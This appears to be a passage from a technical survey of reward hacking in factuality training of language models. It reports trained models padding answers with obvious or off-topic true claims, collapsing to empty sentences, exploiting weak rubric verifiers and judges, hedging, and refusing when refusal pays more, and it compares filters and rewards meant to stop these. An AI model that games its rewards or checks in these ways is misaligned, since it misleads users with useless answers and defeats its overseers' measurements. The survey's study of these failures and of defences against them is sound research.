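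Ramnath and colleagues then added a reward for lexical diversity, and the model started leaving explanations unfinished. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped before discussing Venus.

The diversity formula helps to explain why. It multiplies together the shares of two-, three- and four-word sequences that are unique. The repeated snow leopard sentence scores about 0.22, while a single copy scores 1. Stopping after one sentence therefore earns the full diversity score and keeps the factuality reward, but the explanation is still useless. The formula also misses much of the repetition in a text that rewords the same fact.

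Ramnath and colleagues give examples but don't report how often the behavior occurs. They saw similar repetition in a larger model that they had not trained on these rewards, so the rewards may have strengthened a tendency that small models already had.

Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with plain GRPO on the same reward that led Qwen3.5-9B to copy. Llama's reward rose from 87.3% to 99.8%, while the share of correct short answers in its text fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. Its answers averaged under eight words, and the most frequent sentences were "A film was made." and "A song was released." Copying fell from 45.5% to 4.6%, so a developer tracking only copying would have seen an improvement.

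### How the CORE filter chooses claims

The CORE filter works between claim splitting and checking. Let $w_i$ be the weight of claim $i$, and let $x_i$ be 1 if the filter keeps the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The filter solves a small optimization problem:

$$\max \sum_i w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if either claim entails the other}, \qquad \sum_i (p - a_i)\,x_i \le 0.$$

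Here $a_i$ is 1 if claim $i$ is entailed by its source sentence, and 0 otherwise. The last condition requires at least a share $p$ of the kept claims to be entailed by their source sentences, which limits the effect of claims the splitter invented. The condition on pairs removes repetition, because two wordings of the same fact entail each other and only one can stay.

The weight measures how surprising a claim is to someone who knows only what is true of nearly everything in the domain. Jiang and colleagues call those background statements bleached claims. Their list for biographies has nine templates, among them that the subject is a person, breathes, exists, and is known to somebody. If $H$ is the list, the weight is

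$$w(c) = -\log P(c \mid H) \;\approx\; \min_{h \in H}\, -\log p_\theta(c \mid h).$$

The probability $p_\theta$ comes from a graded entailment model, which outputs how likely a hypothesis is given a premise instead of choosing one of three labels. The model takes one bleached claim at a time as its premise, and the weight comes from the one that makes $c$ most probable.

As a safeguard, if an ordinary NLI classifier predicts that a bleached claim entails $c$, the weight drops to just below zero and the filter leaves $c$ out. The printed formula for this step in the paper's appendix does the opposite, so an implementer should follow the verbal description.

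Suppose a splitter extracts five claims from a short text about Marlow, who was in fact born in May 1893. The probabilities are invented, and the weights use natural logarithms.

| Claim | Probability given the bleached claims | Weight | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow existed | 1.00 | just below 0 | yes |
| Marlow designed a bridge | 0.02 | 3.9 | yes |
| Marlow designed the Harwick footbridge | 0.001 | 6.9 | yes |
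| Marlow was born in 1893 | 0.01 | 4.6 | yes |
| Marlow was born on 14 March 1893 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | no |

Plain precision is 4 out of 5, or 0.80. The filter drops Marlow's existence. The footbridge claim entails the vaguer claim about a bridge, and the full date entails the year, so the filter can keep only one claim from each pair. The possible totals are:

- footbridge and full date: 16.1
- a bridge and full date: 13.1
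- footbridge and year: 11.5
- a bridge and year: 8.5

The filter keeps the claims about the footbridge and the full date. Evidence supports one of them, so filtered precision is 0.50. Restating the footbridge claim ten times would raise plain precision to 0.93, but the filtered score would stay at 0.50 as long as the entailment model recognizes the restatements.

With equal weights, all four combinations would tie, and the score would be 0.50 or 1.00 depending on which one the solver returned. Informativeness weights also stop a model from earning credit by asserting every alternative. Suppose a model doesn't know how a coin landed and writes that it landed heads and tails. Equal weights favor keeping "heads" and "tails" as separate claims, one of which must be right. With informativeness weights, the combined claim is so improbable that its weight exceeds the sum of the other two, so the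 filter keeps only that claim and the score is zero.

The table gives the precision that Jiang and colleagues measured with and without the filter, in percent.

| Task and base metric | Filter | Mistral, normal | Mistral, trivial | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, trivial | GPT-2, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | no | 54.0 | 83.0 | 78.0 | 82.2 | 35.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore | yes | 49.6 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 0.68 | 5.35 |
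| Biographies, SAFE | no | 61.7 | 84.8 | 80.6 | 70.3 | 36.0 |
| Biographies, SAFE | yes | 61.3 | 29.6 | 14.5 | 0.35 | 4.37 |
| Medical questions, SAFE | no | 83.4 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 49.5 | 39.5 |
| Medical questions, SAFE | yes | 71.3 | 4.23 | 1.76 | 0.0 | 0.07 |

Normal text scores highest in every row with the filter. In the mixing experiment, the corrupted biographies also never scored higher than the clean ones after filtering. GPT-2's scores near zero probably mean that an answer with no claims left counts as zero. A reward would need the same rule.

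Normal medical answers lost 12 points. They may contain many repeated or obvious claims, or the filter may have removed good claims. The scores alone don't show which.

### Weak points of the filter

A developer can write the bleached claims by hand or have a language model propose them, and the choice determines what counts as obvious. The list for biographies includes "is famous" and "is a star", which are false of most people. The filter runs before the checker, so a biography that wrongly calls an obscure engineer famous is not penalized. A developer could avoid this by checking every claim first and letting the filter remove only supported ones, but that takes more searches.

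The list also describes the domain, so it doesn't account for information already in the question. If someone asks about "the footballer Adil Rami", the claim that he plays football adds nothing, but it is kept because it is surprising enough relative to "is a person".

The weights affect only which claims the filter keeps. Every kept claim counts equally, so the filter does little against an answer that is vague throughout. If Marlow's biography omitted the wrong birthday, the filter would keep the year instead and the filtered score would rise from 0.50 to 1.00. A text with only the footbridge claim would also get 1.00.

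Filtered precision therefore still needs a recall term. Computing F1@K from the filtered counts would add one and lower the score of the biography padded with 20 obvious claims from 0.92 back to 0.70. Informative but off-topic claims would still pass unless the developer turns on CORE's optional relevance check, and Amatya and colleagues found that one such reward rises with the number of off-topic claims.

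The filter keeps a duplicate when the entailment model misses that two claims are equivalent. Shared words can also mislead the model, as in McCoy and colleagues' tests, so the filter may treat two different facts as one and drop one of them. Jiang and colleagues tried three NLI models and found that the resulting scores correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, but they compared the models on Mistral's normal biographies, where the filter had the least to remove.

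*DnDScore* (2024) applied the filter to claims from several splitting methods and recommends it to keep duplicated facts from inflating scores. After filtering, every method left an average of 19 to 25 claims per text, but the filter missed some equivalent claims about the rapper Dr. Dre. A few missed duplicates hardly change a benchmark score, but a policy under training would produce more of whatever wording the filter misses.

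Jiang and colleagues did not test the filter under that pressure. They tuned their models to imitate a fixed set of bad texts and never used the filtered score as a reward, so training did not push the models to get around the filter. They also warn that the filter does not guard against every adversarial text.

Computation is less of an obstacle. A response with 23 claims has 506 ordered pairs to test for entailment, or about 19 million for a run of 38,400 such responses, but small classifiers can process the pairs in batches. The optimization problem is also tiny for a few dozen claims.

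### Training rewards with similar filters

No published training run appears to have used CORE's filter as the reward, but several have used parts of the idea. Pham and colleagues' Authored-Sentence Credit gives no credit to empty sentences, which it identifies using the question instead of a list of bleached claims. As a result, nobody has to write such a list, and the test adapts to what the user already knows.

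When they removed this test and retrained Qwen3.5-9B, the share of empty sentences rose from 13.3% to 19.1%. The error rate of the model's own sentences doubled on one set of expert questions, from 3.7% to 7.5%, but fell slightly on two other datasets. The version without the test was trained only once. Its share of empty sentences was still lower than the untrained model's 27.9%, so other parts of the method also discourage them.

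In the Llama run that collapsed to "A film was made.", the test flagged only 59% of the supported sentences that the model had written itself, although almost all the answers were useless. The test also judges each sentence alone, so a policy could reword a supported sentence and earn credit again. The full method produced 46% more supported sentences in the model's own words, but the answers' average coverage of key points in reference answers rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Much of that gap may be material that the model used to copy and now rewords, but some could be repetition.

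*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report on a medical language model, uses the term "redundancy-induced dilution" for padding an answer with true but low-value statements. The remedy groups claims by the similarity of their embeddings (numerical representations of meaning) and keeps one claim per group. The factuality reward is then

$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\,\frac{\sum_k w_k\, I_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $I_k$ is 1 if the evidence refutes claim $k$ or leaves it uncertain, and 0 if it supports it. The penalty applies in full only to answers that already do well on a separate medical rubric, so that the policy doesn't simply write less.

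The weight $w_k$ is the claim's highest similarity to any sentence in the response. The Baichuan team intends this to pick out the core statements, but it probably isn't reliable. The claim "Marlow was a person" would match almost perfectly if the response gave it its own sentence, while an important detail inside a long sentence would match less well. Grouping removes restatements, but many different obvious claims could still dilute the effect of an error. Grouping by similarity can also merge claims that differ in one crucial number. The team reports that its cache of past verdicts, which matches claims in the same way, can mix up claims that give different doses.

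With this training stage, the share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and the share of uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. Both are shares of all claims, so they would also fall if the model merely added safe ones. The score on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1, which is some evidence that answers did not become empty. But the comparison covers the whole training stage and doesn't isolate the effect of grouping duplicates.

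*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards the policy for covering a checklist of verified facts that the starting model already expresses. Repeating a fact can't increase coverage, and neither can stating an obvious one that isn't on the list. However, the reward also includes a score for the truthfulness of the policy's claims, which padding could still raise. The checklist also gives no credit for facts the starting model didn't state.

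The test most similar to CORE's test on pairs comes from *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026), in which a model keeps a written list of facts about an environment and predicts what it will observe next. One reward penalizes any pair of facts whose entailment or contradiction score exceeds 0.5. Another removes individual facts and measures how many of them the prediction needed, which tests usefulness more directly than surprise does. A long answer to a person has no next observation to predict, so a developer would need a substitute, such as testing whether someone can still answer the original question after a claim is removed.

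## True statements that do not answer the question

In an early training run, Chen and colleagues asked their model who Leon Wildes is. It replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail because their checker, VeriScore, has no separate step for relevance. A model would score equally well if it answered every question by reciting the same Wikipedia article.

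Evidence supports filler claims, but they don't help answer the question. Unlike obvious claims, they can be specific and informative, so a test for surprising content doesn't remove them.

### Adding relevance to the reward

Chen and colleagues' remedy was to score relevance too. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, their reward is

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu W.$$

The first term is a smoothed precision, and the second rewards detail. $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. A response that doesn't put its reasoning and answer in separate tags, as the format requires, gets −1 instead.

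The judge is Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model that training starts from. It writes its own answer to the question as a reference, then decides whether that answer or the trained model's is better. Its instructions are to ignore length and not to check facts.

The model first learned to imitate its own most precise responses to 3,000 questions. It was then trained with GRPO on another 4,000 questions, with four responses to each. In the final evaluation, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the starting model's on six sets of questions, so a win rate of 50% means that training left the answers about as helpful as before. The table gives averages over the six sets.

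| Terms in the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, light detail | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
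| All three, heavy detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The run rewarded for precision and detail looks like the best of the five on factuality, with the highest precision and 63% more supported claims than the starting model, but it also has the lowest win rate. When Chen and colleagues looked more closely at its answers, they found general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. They don't report how common such statements were.

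Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by 1.6 points and reduced the number of supported claims by one per answer, but raised the win rate by 10.9 points. With the heavy detail weight, the win rate fell below 50% again despite the relevance term.

The DPO baseline also shows why precision alone is a poor measure of answer quality. Its precision was 67.8%, almost the same as the 68.1% of the run rewarded for precision and relevance, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Its training pairs had similar lengths, so controlling for length did not preserve answer quality.

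The win rate averaged 54.4% but varied between question sets. It was 65.2% on LongFact, which asks about particular objects and concepts, but 47.1% on the hard part of Factory, where even leading models had low precision. Precision rose most on Factory, from 22.2% to 54.8%. These results fit the earlier argument that the pressure towards empty text is strongest where the model knows least, although one set of questions is weak evidence for it.

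The example that Chen and colleagues chose to illustrate their main model still contains some filler. When asked about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York, the starting model listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine among the hospital's psychiatrists. The trained model dropped such inventions and added the street address, but it also wrote that the hospital is "equipped to handle emergency situations", which is true of most hospitals.

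### Why rewarding detail invites filler

Developers add a detail term because a reward for precision is supposed to make answers shorter. In this experiment it didn't. Supported claims rose from 17.5 after the imitation stage to 30.0 under the reward for precision alone. The 1 in the denominator may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues put it there to avoid dividing by zero, but it also favors longer answers at equal precision $P$:

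$$\frac{S}{T+1} = P \cdot \frac{T}{T+1}.$$

An answer with 4 supported claims out of 5 gets 0.67, while one with 40 out of 50 gets 0.78, although both have a precision of 0.8. A single true claim gets only 0.5, and an answer with no claims gets 0. This discourages one-sentence answers, but adding more claims soon makes little difference. At a precision of 0.8, going from 50 claims to 100 adds less than 0.01.

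The smoothing also lowers the threshold at which adding a claim raises the expected score. The chance that the new claim is supported must exceed $S/(T+1)$, rather than $S/T$ as with plain precision. For the answer with 4 supported claims out of 5, the threshold is 0.67 instead of 0.8.

The detail term increases slightly with every supported claim, whatever the claim is about. Suppose the model has already written its 20 claims about Edith Marlow, the designer of the Harwick footbridge, and 14 of them are supported. It could add a guess about her life with an even chance of being right, or a true statement about suspension bridges. The guess would lower the expected first term from 0.667 to 0.659, and the statement would raise it to 0.682. The expected detail term would also be higher with the statement, which is certain to count as supported. A model can produce many true statements about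 engineering even when it may be able to produce very few about an obscure engineer.

This explains how precision and detail could rise together in the second run. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the increase from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims directly added only about 0.002 to the reward, equivalent to a quarter of a point of precision. The rise in precision itself added about twenty times as much. Such a small detail term made a surprisingly large difference, but Chen and colleagues report only one result per setting, so some of the gap may be chance.

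A larger detail weight also makes riskier claims worthwhile. For Marlow's biography, the chance at which a new claim breaks even falls from 0.67 without the detail term to 0.58 at $\lambda = 0.1$. This is consistent with the rise in unsupported claims from 12.8 to 17.0 when the weight went up.

Because the reward is a sum, enough filler can also offset the loss of a comparison. Winning adds 0.1, and nine true but irrelevant claims would add as much to the score of Marlow's biography through the first term alone. With $\lambda = 0.1$, six would be enough. Beyond that point, more padding raises the total reward even if it turns a certain win into a certain loss. A developer could instead count the factual terms only when the answer passes the relevance test. But if every response to a prompt fails, they all get the same reward, and that prompt gives GRPO no training signal.

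### Relevance judges can be wrong

The relevance term depends on its judge, and a policy can learn what the judge prefers. Chen and colleagues' judge does not check facts and compares each answer with its own, so a confident tone or a tidy layout might be enough to win. The gain in win rate held up when GPT-4o judged the answers, which is some evidence against this, but no people rated them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a test environment where they plant known biases in a judge and study how easily a policy discovers each one and how far it can exploit it.

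Some developers instead use a reward model, a network that gives each response a single score. Many reward models can't reliably tell whether a response answers the question. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo, et al., 2026) tested eight of them on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed responses. In 226 of the pairs, the flawed response is a fluent answer to a different prompt, either a related question or an altered version of the instruction.

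The reward models preferred the on-topic response in 47% to 92% of these pairs. Four of the eight scored between 47% and 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Model size was a poor predictor of the score, since one model with 3 billion parameters reached 89% and one with 20 billion reached only 67%.

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair the models without retraining them. They estimated which directions in a model's internal representation distinguish flawed responses that fool it, and removed those directions from the vector that converts the representation into a score. This raised accuracy by an average of 21.1 points on the kinds of flaw they targeted, all from law and compliance. On the off-topic pairs, which they did not target, accuracy rose by an average of about 6 points, though it fell slightly for two of the models.

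An answer to the wrong question should be easier to spot than one that starts on topic and then drifts, like the one about Leon Wildes. A developer can test for both before training. For the first, they can submit a good answer to one training question as the answer to a similar one. For the second, they can keep the opening of a good answer and replace the rest with true sentences about the wider subject.

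### Gaming a rubric

A rubric tests relevance more specifically by listing what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A language model, called the verifier, marks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. Facts about immigration law should earn nothing under a rubric for "Who is Leon Wildes?"

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric-based rewards on medical and science questions. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models that were not used in training checked the verifiers' verdicts. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B's matched on 92% of each.

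Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met and calculated the weighted share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% during the medical run and from 63% to 75% during the science run. By the end of both runs, according to the panel, the policy's answers did not meet most of the criteria for which it was newly credited. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

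Among 53,447 wrongly credited criteria, the most common error, at 32.9%, was giving credit when the response met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In 21.1% of the cases, the verifier accepted text on the right topic that did not make the required claim. Filler that stays close to the subject can therefore pass even a test for specific content. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

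The problem persisted in the medical run even with the strong verifier. The panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while relevance fell by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from the makeup of the rubrics. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, those that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried only 8.6%. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it might ramble or mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of penalizing criteria they met fell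 slightly. The steepest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for criteria that reward safety disclaimers, which a policy can satisfy with a stock sentence. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

Factual precision might not have shown much of this decline. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but not a higher proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). The judges' instructions tie the factual rating to the number of errors, so a longer answer with the same error rate gets a lower rating. Readers may well agree with the judges, because one wrong dose is harder to find in a long answer. These are correlations from a single run per setting, so they don't prove that the rubrics caused the padding.

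Generic criteria make the problem worse because they recur across prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give the example of a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized". They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had two judges grade it on a separate benchmark. The model's score from the training judge rose to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell.

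Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no shortcut earns a reward every time. On science questions, dropping about half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger judge late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the remedy. Dropping criteria can't add a missing penalty for filler. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method for repairing defects in the rubrics before training starts.

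### Requiring every sentence to be necessary

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) treat a rubric score as a kind of recall and combine it with a new kind of precision. Their reward, FORK, counts a sentence towards precision only if it is both correct and necessary.

A language model first splits the response into $n$ units of about a sentence each. A grader then decides which units contribute to each criterion that the response meets. Every such criterion has one point of credit, which its contributing units share equally. If $m_{ji}$ is 1 when unit $i$ contributes to criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $K_j$ is the number of units that contribute to criterion $j$, the unit's credit is

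$$c_i = \sum_{j:\,K_j>0} \frac{m_{ji}}{K_j}.$$

The grader sets a threshold $\tau$ for the response, and a unit is necessary ($N_i = 1$) if its credit is at least $\tau$. The grader separately judges whether the unit is correct ($C_i = 1$). Precision and the reward are then

$$\text{Prec} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i C_i, \qquad R = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{Prec}\cdot\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\,\text{Prec} + \text{Rec}},$$

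where Rec is the weighted share of criteria met. With $\beta = 1$ the reward is the ordinary harmonic mean, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight.

Suppose the rubric for "Who was Edith Marlow?" has three equally weighted criteria: her best-known bridge, her year of birth and where she trained. The answer below has five true sentences, and the grader's threshold is 0.5.

| Sentence | Credit | Necessary |
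|---|---|---|
| Marlow designed the Harwick footbridge. | 0.5 | yes |
| She was born in 1893. | 1 | yes |
| The footbridge at Harwick was her design. | 0.5 | yes |
| Footbridges carry people on foot. | 0 | no |
| Many footbridges hang from steel cables. | 0 | no |

The padded answer has a precision of 0.60, a recall of 0.67 and a reward of 0.63. Without its last three sentences, precision would be 1.00 and the reward 0.80. If each sentence counted as one claim, Chen and colleagues' first term would instead be higher for the padded answer, at 0.83 compared with 0.67 for the short one.

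The threshold cannot separate the two sentences about the footbridge, because they have the same credit. At $\tau = 0.6$ it would reject both, although one of them is needed. It could also reject needed sentences when a criterion asks for three symptoms, if the answer gives each symptom its own sentence and each sentence gets a third of a point.

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with this reward and several alternatives. In the table, GPT-5.4 measures precision using FORK's definition. The win rate compares each trained model with the starting model, judged without the rubric.

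| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Win rate (%) | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| Overall preference over the starting model | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4 | 3,584 |
| FORK with a simpler necessity test | 33.8 | 47.7 | 44.0 | 4,312 |
| FORK, $\beta = 1$ | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

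The rubric-only reward produced some extreme padding. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then answered again several times. Two criteria were added, requiring every part of the response to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They hardly helped, because they are two items on a long list and a policy can earn more by satisfying the others.

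FORK kept most of the gain in recall and avoided most of the padding. Averaging precision and recall instead of taking their harmonic mean gave 55.3% precision but only 26.2% recall, because a high score on one could make up for a low score on the other. Chen and colleagues' sum also allows this.

However, FORK did not make the model more accurate. GPT-5.4 rated its factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the starting model and 3.77 for the rubric-only model. FORK's answers won mainly because they were more complete and safer. Its lead over its closest rivals depends on the judge's instructions. With a different judge prompt, FORK won 84.8% of comparisons, compared with 84.6% for the version with the simpler necessity test.

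To test the necessity labels, Ryu and colleagues took 40 responses from the starting model and deleted units, beginning with those marked unnecessary. Rubric recall hardly fell until 40% of the units were gone. When the labels came from the simpler test of asking the grader directly about necessity, recall declined from the start. The grader is still less reliable on necessity than on factual correctness. Its direct judgments of necessity correlated at only 0.53 with those of three stronger models, compared with 0.70 for factual correctness.

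A policy might also game FORK. Because FORK works sentence by sentence, the policy could add filler to a sentence that contains a needed fact. It could also write sentences close enough to a criterion's topic for the grader to count them as contributing, as the verifiers in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs often did. A developer who already has an entailment checker could use it to label correctness, instead of prompting a language model as FORK does, but necessity would still depend on the rubric. If the rubric omitted where Marlow is buried, a correct sentence about her grave would lower the reward as much as an invented one.

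## Hedging, vagueness and refusing to answer

A relevance requirement keeps a model from filling an answer with facts about something else, but the model may still lack the fact needed to answer the question. It can then hedge its guess, give a less specific answer, or decline to answer. Readers often want these responses when the model is uncertain. Such a response becomes gaming when it gets a higher reward than a better answer the model could have given.

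### How each check treats a safer answer

Suppose someone asks a model when Edith Marlow was born. The evidence gives May 1893, and the model's best guess is 14 March 1893. The last column shows the word overlap that a question-based check like QAGS would compute for "When was Marlow born?"

| Answer | Entailment check | Extractor of verifiable claims | Question check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marlow was born on 14 March 1893. | fails | one claim, fails | 0.4 |
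| Marlow may have been born on 14 March 1893. | should fail | depends on what happens to "may" | 0.4 |
| Marlow was born in the 1890s. | passes | one claim, passes | 0 |
| I don't know when Marlow was born. | nothing to check | no claims | no question about the date |

The vague answer, "the 1890s", passes the entailment check because it follows from the evidence. It scores zero on the question check because it shares no words with "May 1893", while the false date gets partial credit for the year. Scoring by word overlap therefore discourages vagueness only by penalizing a correct, cautious answer.

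The effect of vague quantities is harder to predict than that of vague dates. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) records hedges and the precision of quantities as separate features, on the assumption that a more exact quantity is more worth checking. An extractor that applied the same assumption would keep "900 people" and might skip "many people". If it kept the vague claim, even experts might disagree about the label. *NewsBench* (2026) gives the example of a claim that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy deficit in the structure of the UN Security Council. Expert agreement across all its test claims, both vague and exact, was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement.

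The word "may" causes a different problem, because its meaning depends on what somebody knows. Let $E$ be the set of situations that the evidence leaves open and $A$ the set in which a claim is true. The evidence supports the unhedged claim if $E \subseteq A$. On a common reading, it supports "it may be that $A$" whenever $E \cap A$ is not empty, meaning only that the evidence doesn't rule the claim out.

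If a checker rejects a "may" claim only when the evidence contradicts it, adding "may" lets through every claim that the evidence doesn't address. In Song and colleagues' sample, search results were inconclusive for 42% of the claims and contradicted under 3%, so adding "may" to every claim would make more than nine in ten of the failing claims pass. A stricter checker could require evidence that someone actually considers the claim possible, and then hedging would help very few of them pass.

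*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) uses a judge rubric that counts words such as "likely" and "often" as part of the claim, so they affect what the evidence has to show. This is a sensible way to read a careful author, but in a training reward it would also make hedging an easy way to avoid errors.

An extractor can skip a hedged sentence as unverifiable, keep the hedge in the claim, or strip the hedge and check the flat claim. Stripping the hedge makes an honest guess count as a confident error if the guess is wrong. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes the same loss of hedges in systems that store notes from conversations. For example, someone tells an agent that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning", the system stores the promotion as a fact, and a later step gives Alice access she never had.

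Question checks also tend to lose hedges. The answering model should answer that the hedged text doesn't establish Marlow's birthday, but it may return the date instead. *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge* (2024) tested language models on text with "may" and "might" and found that they struggle with such hypothetical statements.

### What happens to verdicts when a hedge is added

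The best measurements are of language models that grade an answer against a reference answer. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had already graded, without changing their substance. The table gives each grader's percentage accuracy on 844 correct and 156 incorrect answers from GPT-4.

| Grader | Correct answers, plain | Correct answers, hedged | Wrong answers, plain | Wrong answers, hedged |
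|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 | 77.4 | 85.3 | 89.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.7 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 73.7 | 82.1 | 88.6 |

Four of the five model graders became more likely to reject an answer when it was hedged, whether it was right or wrong. Human graders' accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% on plain answers to 87.0% on hedged ones. The smallest model grader rejected more than half of the correct answers that admitted doubt, so a policy trained against it would learn to sound certain. The model graders date from 2024, and hedging generally affected the larger ones less, so a current judge may do better.

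This result is the opposite of what the logic of entailment predicts, probably because the task is different. A grader with a reference answer checks whether the response names the right thing. An entailment checker checks whether the evidence supports the sentence, and a hedge can make the sentence easier to support. Comparable measurements for NLI classifiers and claim-by-claim checkers are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that they are lenient towards hedging. Physicians used hedged wording when they wrote entailed sentences for MedNLI, and most of the specialized checkers that Ramprasad and Wallace tested responded to an empty hedging sentence.

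A developer can test how hedging affects their checker by adding "may", "probably" and "I'm not sure, but" to claims that the evidence supports, contradicts or doesn't address, then counting how often the verdict flips. The unaddressed claims matter most because adding "may" could raise their scores the most. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) uses a fixed procedure to generate sentences with such words, which could supply more test items.

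Penalizing hedges with a list of forbidden words would probably fail. Kwon looked at a set of difficult hedges and attributions and added forty terms to such a list, which raised the share of that set it caught from 25% to 92%. On a new set of similar examples, the list caught 14%. Asking a language model whether a sentence hedges worked better. In a separate test, the model found 79% of hedged sentences and a word list found 62%, with about the same precision. A policy under training would still drift towards whatever phrasing the detector misses.

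### When refusing pays more than answering

How a developer scores responses without claims, such as refusals, can greatly affect measured precision. Amatya and colleagues give these responses a precision of zero. Excluding them instead raised measured precision from 0.10 to 0.78 for a model whose answers had shrunk to about a word.

A rule that gives no reward for a bare refusal can still reward a refusal padded with filler, much like the answer about Leon Wildes. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model that Amatya and colleagues trained replied that it had no information on him, explained what garden designers do, and earned a factuality reward of 0.93 out of 1.

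For short questions the incentive is easy to calculate. Let a right answer earn $a$, a wrong one $-w$ and a refusal $u$. A model with a probability $p$ of being right does better by answering if

$$pa - (1-p)w > u, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{u+w}{a+w}.$$

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for a refusal, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above two-thirds. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives only 0.1 for refusing to answer a short-form question. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) rewards a refusal as much as a right answer.

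| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refusal | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| KnowRL with refusals penalized | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0% |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

KnowRL also rewards correct formatting and the share of supported claims in the model's reasoning. On 300 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, while refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%. The model gave five right answers both before and after training, so the whole improvement came from refusals.

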